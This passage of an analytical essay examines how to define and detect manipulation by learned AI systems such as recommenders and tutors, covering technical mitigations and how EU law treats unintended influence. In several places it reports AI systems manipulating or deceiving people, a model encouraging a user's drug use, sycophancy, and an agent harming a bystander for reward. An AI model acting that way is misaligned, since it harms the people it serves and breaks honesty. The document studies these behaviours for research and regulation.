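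*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For the tutor, developers could train a second version to maximise how well pupils explain their answers, then compare the orders the two versions produce. They would also need to train each version several times, because two runs with the same objective can produce different orders.

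Klenk admits that the account might make all generative AI manipulative, in which case it wouldn't help distinguish good uses from bad. It may also be too broad when applied to people. He criticises a simpler theory because it has no category for dressing up for a job interview, which is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and doesn't look like manipulation. But a candidate who wears a suit because suits impress interviewers seems to meet both of Klenk's conditions, unless the suit counts as a reason to hire him.

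### An early definition without covertness

In 2021, *Alignment of Language Agents* proposed a definition of manipulation for systems that communicate in text. A system's message is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and the response has at least one of three causes:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state, such as an unwarranted belief or fear.
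- The person was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on them for not complying.

The system benefits if the response improves its score on its training objective. The paper includes this condition to separate manipulation that training encourages from error. The condition does not require the system to hide or intend anything.

The paper concedes that the definition may be too wide, since it covers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, stories that play on readers' emotions, and jokes that depend on the listener briefly believing something false. The paper accepts this breadth for the sake of safety. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* objects that a definition made of alternatives has the false positives of each one. Such a definition also groups problems that need different remedies. For example, a disclaimer might help someone a system has tricked,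 but it won't help someone under pressure.

We can apply the definition to the feed by treating each line-up as a message. Longer watching benefits the system, so the feed is manipulative if viewers watched because of a faulty mental state or a bypassed judgment. For example, it is manipulative if an exaggerated fear of layoffs keeps them watching, but if the gloom doesn't raise the system's score, it counts as an error. Although the definition doesn't require covertness, applying it still requires some knowledge of the psychological route, which is part of the missing mechanism.

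The test might also classify the tutor as manipulative. Suppose the tutor works by returning to each kind of exercise just before pupils would forget it. The pupils' higher scores raise the tutor's own score, and they come from how memory works, without the pupils deliberating about when to revise. It is unclear whether this bypasses deliberation or simply doesn't involve it, and the paper says philosophers disagree about what bypassing means.

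### Penalties for unnatural change

Developers could also try to train systems to avoid unwanted influence, without first deciding whether it is manipulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* compares how people's preferences would develop with and without a recommender, and penalises the difference.

The researchers use records of what past users saw and chose to train a model that infers each user's preferences and predicts how those preferences will change. They use the model to simulate users with a new recommender before any real person sees it. To approximate having no recommender, they simulate the same users with random recommendations, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

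Let $\hat r(u, \pi)$ be how much a user with preferences $u$ would value the items chosen under policy $\pi$. Training then maximises the expected value of

$$\hat r(u_t, \pi) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0, \pi) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}}, \pi)$$

over time. Here $u_t$ is what the user wants now, $u_0$ is what she wanted at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what she would have wanted by now with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the last two count. A recommender can no longer do well just by giving people new tastes and satisfying them, because the people they would otherwise have been also get a say in the score.

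The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences they could read directly. An ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their starting preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, but the recommendations also suited users' starting and natural preferences. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of the users. However, they had designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and they caution that real people are more complicated.

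The choice of baseline also matters. A random feed influences people too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that natural shifts could make someone more polarised. Ward and colleagues note that a penalty gives the system a reason to hold people to the baseline, for instance by keeping a user from developing a new interest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that using natural change as the standard means giving up on systems that help people improve on it. When that paper strictly required no influence, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of its examples.

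This objection rules out the penalty for the tutor, because its pupils are supposed to end up knowing more than they would have learned from random exercises, and penalising that difference would penalise teaching. The penalty suits the feed better, since the company could penalise changes in economic outlook in the same way as changes in preferences. But the engineers would have to think of including economic outlook, and they would need data on it, which clicks may not provide.

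### Objectives that ignore one path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that removes a system's incentive to change people without penalising change itself. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action, as with a person's political beliefs. The method trains a system as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part.

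Let $a$ be an action, $U$ the quantity that training maximises, and $Z_a$ the delicate state that would result from $a$. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. Path-specific training maximises the expected value of

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that would have resulted from some default action $\bar a$. The action still gets credit for its other effects, but changing $Z$ earns nothing.

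Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way, because it still responds to the actual state of the world.

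They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with completely random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning unlikely to go wrong when nothing is pushing it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because turning on the ranked feed moved people's attitudes in a conservative direction. If that shift was a by-product of ranking for engagement, it happened without any incentive to cause it.

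Suppose the evening feed's engineers treat economic outlook as delicate. If gloom keeps people watching, the new objective removes the feed's incentive to make them gloomy. The method does nothing about gloom that is only a by-product, because the feed had no incentive to cause it. The engineers would also need a causal model of their viewers, because experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where the researchers know every cause. Ward and colleagues later listed two tasks for future work: extending the method to several steps and finding out how much it reduces manipulation in practice.

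Someone also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If pupils' knowledge of mathematics were classed as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching them any. Its developers could instead protect something else, such as pupils' confidence. The tutor could then still learn to teach, but it would have no incentive to raise scores by making children afraid of failing. This is more selective than a general penalty on influence, but only because the developers have already decided which influence is acceptable.

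### Presuming that unexplained influence is covert

If a learned system changes people and nobody can explain how, we could also put the burden of proof on the developer and treat the influence as covert until the developer shows otherwise. Carroll and colleagues conclude that precautions against manipulation are probably justified while nobody can measure it reliably. They are less keen on proposals to classify all intentional influence as manipulative, because almost any AI system that deals with people influences them, and the tutor has to do so to be useful.

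A presumption is milder than those proposals because a developer can rebut it, but how much milder depends on what counts as a rebuttal. If the developer must explain the mechanism, the school has to stop using the tutor. The same requirement would have kept aspirin off the market, because nobody knew how it worked when it was first sold. If the developer only has to show measured effects that people approve of, the school can keep the tutor, and the presumption amounts to the effects test with the burden of proof on the developer.

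Placing the burden there makes sense for the evening feed, because the company would no longer gain by never looking for effects.

The cost falls mainly on small developers. Suppose the tutor's trial had 200 pupils in each group. By the same formula as for the feed, it could detect a shift of about

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{200}} \approx 0.28$$

standard deviations. That is enough to show a clear improvement in exam scores, but nowhere near enough to rule out a change in pupils' mood as small as the gloom. For that, the developers would need about 157,000 pupils per group. If the rule required them to rule out every small side effect, the video company could comply and the tutor's developers could not, although the feed affects far more people.

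A workable rule would exempt effects below a certain size, with a lower threshold for systems with more users. Half a percentage point is 50,000 changed answers among ten million viewers, but only two among 400 pupils. Even then, the presumption would only govern how we treat an influence while we are ignorant of it, and would not make the tutor's influence covert.

The table compares what each approach needs and how it treats the two systems.

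| Approach | What someone has to know | Evening feed | Mathematics tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of measured effects | The effects, from trials, and people's reactions | Covert for unaware viewers who would mind the gloom | Passes, if trials find no bad side effects |
| Wishes before and approval after | The kind of change, and answers from both times | Fails for viewers who did not want the change | Passes for willing pupils |
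| Indifference (Klenk) | The system's function and why it selects its outputs | Manipulates people into watching; the gloom counts only if it is a means to that | Depends on whether the exam tests understanding |
| Benefit plus a faulty cause (*Alignment of Language Agents*) | The training objective and part of the psychological route | Undecided until someone knows the route | Possibly manipulative |
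| Penalty for unnatural change | A baseline and a model of how users change | Could reduce the gloom, if engineers include it | Penalises teaching |
| Path-specific objective | A causal model and a list of delicate states | Removes any incentive for gloom, but not a by-product | Works only if mathematical knowledge is not delicate |
| Presumption of covertness | Nothing at first, then whatever a rebuttal requires | Covert until the company shows otherwise | Covert until a trial or an explanation clears it |

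## How European Union law treats influence that nobody designed

Regulators can't wait until someone explains the evening feed before they decide whether it is lawful. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already bans some manipulative AI systems, and some of the systems it covers influence people in ways that their own developers don't understand. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) and took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It applies if four conditions hold together:

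1. Someone markets the system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
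4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act defines few of these terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines are non-binding advice for national authorities, which enforce the ban and can act on complaints from the public. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

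The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows no change to the wording of Article 5(1)(a). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are in force and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### Techniques beyond a person's consciousness

While the Act was still a draft, Bermúdez and colleagues argued that a ban limited to stimuli too weak to notice would miss most of the AI influence that worries people, including recommenders that exploit outrage. The Commission adopted a reading close to their broader definition, under which it is enough that people are unaware of how an influence works or of its effects on their decisions and opinions.

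The feed's viewers are unaware of both. On this reading, an influence can be subliminal even if everyone else is unaware of both too.

The word "technique" makes the law hard to apply to influence that nobody designed. The Commission's examples of techniques include flashed images, sounds masked by other sounds, and designs that draw attention away from something. A habit of ending the evening with layoffs might count if the word is read broadly, but an authority would struggle to accuse a company of using a technique that nobody had yet found.

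### Purpose without intention

The Commission says that "purposefully" doesn't require a human purpose. In its reading, the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulation from training data that contains many examples of it, or because manipulating people earns better ratings when developers train it on human feedback. The model that learned to encourage Pedro's drug use fits the second case. A system may also learn to deceive people because deception improves its performance.

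The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so a warning like the one in the autocomplete experiments would not automatically make a system lawful.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't define "incidental". One natural reading relies on incentives, so that an effect such as viewers' gloom is incidental only if it is a by-product and does not itself keep them watching. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed a similar distinction, using incentives and a behavioural notion of intent to separate systematic manipulation from accidents.

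On that reading, the evening feed's engineers can't tell whether the exception covers them until they find out whether gloom increases viewing. They wouldn't need to understand the whole ranking model to find that out.

### An informed decision

The words "or the effect" matter most when neither users nor developers know how a system influences people, because they let an authority apply the ban even if nobody intended to distort behaviour. The effect need not have happened yet if the evidence shows that it is likely. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply if users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider had not taken suitable precautions, even though the provider wanted to make people healthier. An authority could establish all this without knowing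 how training produced the advice.

According to the Commission, a person needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on their behaviour to make an informed decision. Of the six objects of awareness, this includes the effect, at least in general form, but not the route or the origin. The law therefore requires a fairly coarse $K$, which a randomised trial could help to provide.

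Elsewhere the Commission says that manipulation usually involves covert techniques that lead people to decisions they might not have made if they were "fully aware of the influences at play". This is close to the counterfactual-disapproval test, but like Strudler's counterfactual, it concerns whether the influence would still work, not whether people would disapprove of it. The Commission doesn't specify what full awareness includes here, so the problem of choosing $K$ arises again. It also expects lawful persuasion to include an explanation of the system's objectives and functioning, and the evening feed's company could explain only the objectives.

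A more basic problem is that gloom isn't a decision. A viewer may expect a recession and do nothing about it. The Commission counts distorted opinions and beliefs as part of impaired decision-making, but the Act still requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, such as turning down a job.

Authorities normally ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the affected group. A shift of half a percentage point suggests that the feed barely affects the average viewer. The Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals instead, for example when a system tailors its manipulation to each person, but that doesn't help when nobody can identify the people the feed affected.

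### Significant harm

The harm condition probably excludes the evening feed even if the feed meets all the other conditions. The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. But it says the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". A very slight drop in mood would not meet that standard, even if it affected ten million people. The standard might be met if a much smaller number became seriously depressed and made harmful decisions, but the average shift doesn't show whether there are any such people.

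One of the Commission's examples of a system unlikely to cause significant harm is a music platform that infers its listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The evening feed is similar but has no such safeguard. However, mild pessimism about the economy is much less serious than depression.

An authority must also find a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The Commission says that a system's opacity may affect this finding, but doesn't say which side it favours. Opacity might help a company by preventing the authority from showing how the system caused the harm, or hurt a company that can't offer another explanation. A company isn't responsible for harm from outside events that it could neither foresee nor control, such as a viewer becoming depressed because her brother lost his job.

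The authority also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if it did not. This distinguishes companies that failed to look for a harm from those that, like their users, could not reasonably have known about it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so the company could hardly have called the risk unforeseeable. A video company with no reason to suspect an effect on economic outlook would have a better defence. If a company released a model that gave the advice Pedro received, the case would be easy, because the harm is serious and anyone who read the conversation could foresee it.

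The 2026 amendments added bans that are easier to apply to unintended behaviour. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a provider can break these bans without intending such output, if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. No one has to prove that the system distorted a decision. Such a rule is possible because people can recognise the forbidden images. Lawmakers couldn't write the same kind of rule for the feed, since nobody knows which line-ups to forbid.

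### Which criticisms the law has answered

Much of the criticism of Article 5 concerns earlier drafts. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) examined the 2021 proposal, which banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Cohen objected that the ban covered only hidden content, such as images shown too briefly to see, when the greater danger of machine learning is that it can find and exploit individual weaknesses. The final text largely addresses this by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques and covering effects as well as objectives.

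Cohen also criticised a related ban, now Article 5(1)(b), for treating vulnerability as a property of certain groups. The final version still covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission has partly addressed this by saying that exploiting other weaknesses, such as loneliness, may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Two of Cohen's objections still apply to the evening feed. One is that a causal link to harm is hard to prove when nobody can explain the system. The Commission acknowledges this problem in its remark about opacity but does not solve it. The other is that the ban neglects collective harm. Widespread manipulation of voters could damage a democracy without physically or psychologically harming any voter. The final text mentions groups, and the Commission accepts that harm to individuals may come with wider harm to society, but it still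 requires significant effects on individuals.

Cohen's proposed remedy would not help when neither users nor developers know how a system influences people. It would restrict the use of AI intended to change a person's behaviour by exploiting weaknesses inferred from that person's data. Nobody intended the gloom, so it would fall outside this rule even more clearly than it falls outside the present one.

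Franklin and colleagues commented on the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. They complained that it left key terms undefined, and the Commission has since explained most of them, though only in non-binding guidelines. They also wanted an informed decision to require understanding how far the AI system influences it, and the Commission now takes roughly this position. They feared that companies would exploit the text's exemption for some subliminal techniques used in approved therapy. The final article has no such exemption, although a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble still protects lawful medical treatment.

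Their most relevant proposal was to cover changes in preferences as well as behaviour. A recommender might change what people want now and affect what they do only much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. The Act's final text still refers only to behaviour and decisions. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, similarly worries that a chatbot could worsen a user's mental health over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Krook accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but doubts that it will prevent this kind.

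Cohen and Krook both think the EU relies too much on transparency. Cohen argues that people can't keep up with systems designed to find their weaknesses, however many notices they read. Krook cites evidence that labelling a system as AI may increase users' trust in it. The Commission nevertheless puts transparency first in its list of measures that companies should take.

### The Digital Services Act

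The Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, requires online platforms to disclose information about their systems and look for risks, even if nobody has shown that those systems manipulate anyone.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including the most important criteria and why they matter. The company behind the evening feed could comply by explaining that it uses each person's viewing history to rank videos by predicted minutes watched. Viewers would then know the feed's aim, but not that it tends to end on videos about layoffs, which the engineers may not know either. Cohen similarly argued that the value of the Act's advertising rules depends on how much detail counts as "meaningful information".

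Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. The Commission notes that companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks.

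Under Article 40, researchers who are independent of commercial interests and approved by a national regulator can get access to platform data to study these risks. A separate rule gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

These rules suit population-level influence better than the ban does, because a risk to civic discourse can exist even if no individual can show they were harmed. An average effect from a trial is direct evidence of such a risk, whereas under Article 5(1)(a) the authority would still need to connect that effect to harmful decisions. The company must also investigate before anyone complains, which matters when victims don't know they were harmed. It can reduce a risk without understanding the mechanism, for instance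 by testing several versions of its ranking and choosing the one with the smallest effect.

The evening feed has only ten million users, so the company wouldn't have to assess systemic risks or open its data to vetted researchers, even though the feed could change 50,000 answers about the economy. The company would have to disclose the feed's main parameters, but only if the feed shows videos that users upload, because the Act's platform rules don't cover a service that distributes only its own programmes.

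If the feed grew to 60 million users in the EU, the Digital Services Act would require the company to assess the feed's risks, and vetted researchers could request records of what people watched. Those records would show what the feed offered and how long people watched, but not their moods. Researchers could survey volunteers and link the answers to the records, though this would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial. They could also request the results of any experiments in which the company had measured users' economic outlook. But the Act doesn't specifically require such experiments, so the company could complete its assessment every year without discovering that the feed made users gloomier about the economy.
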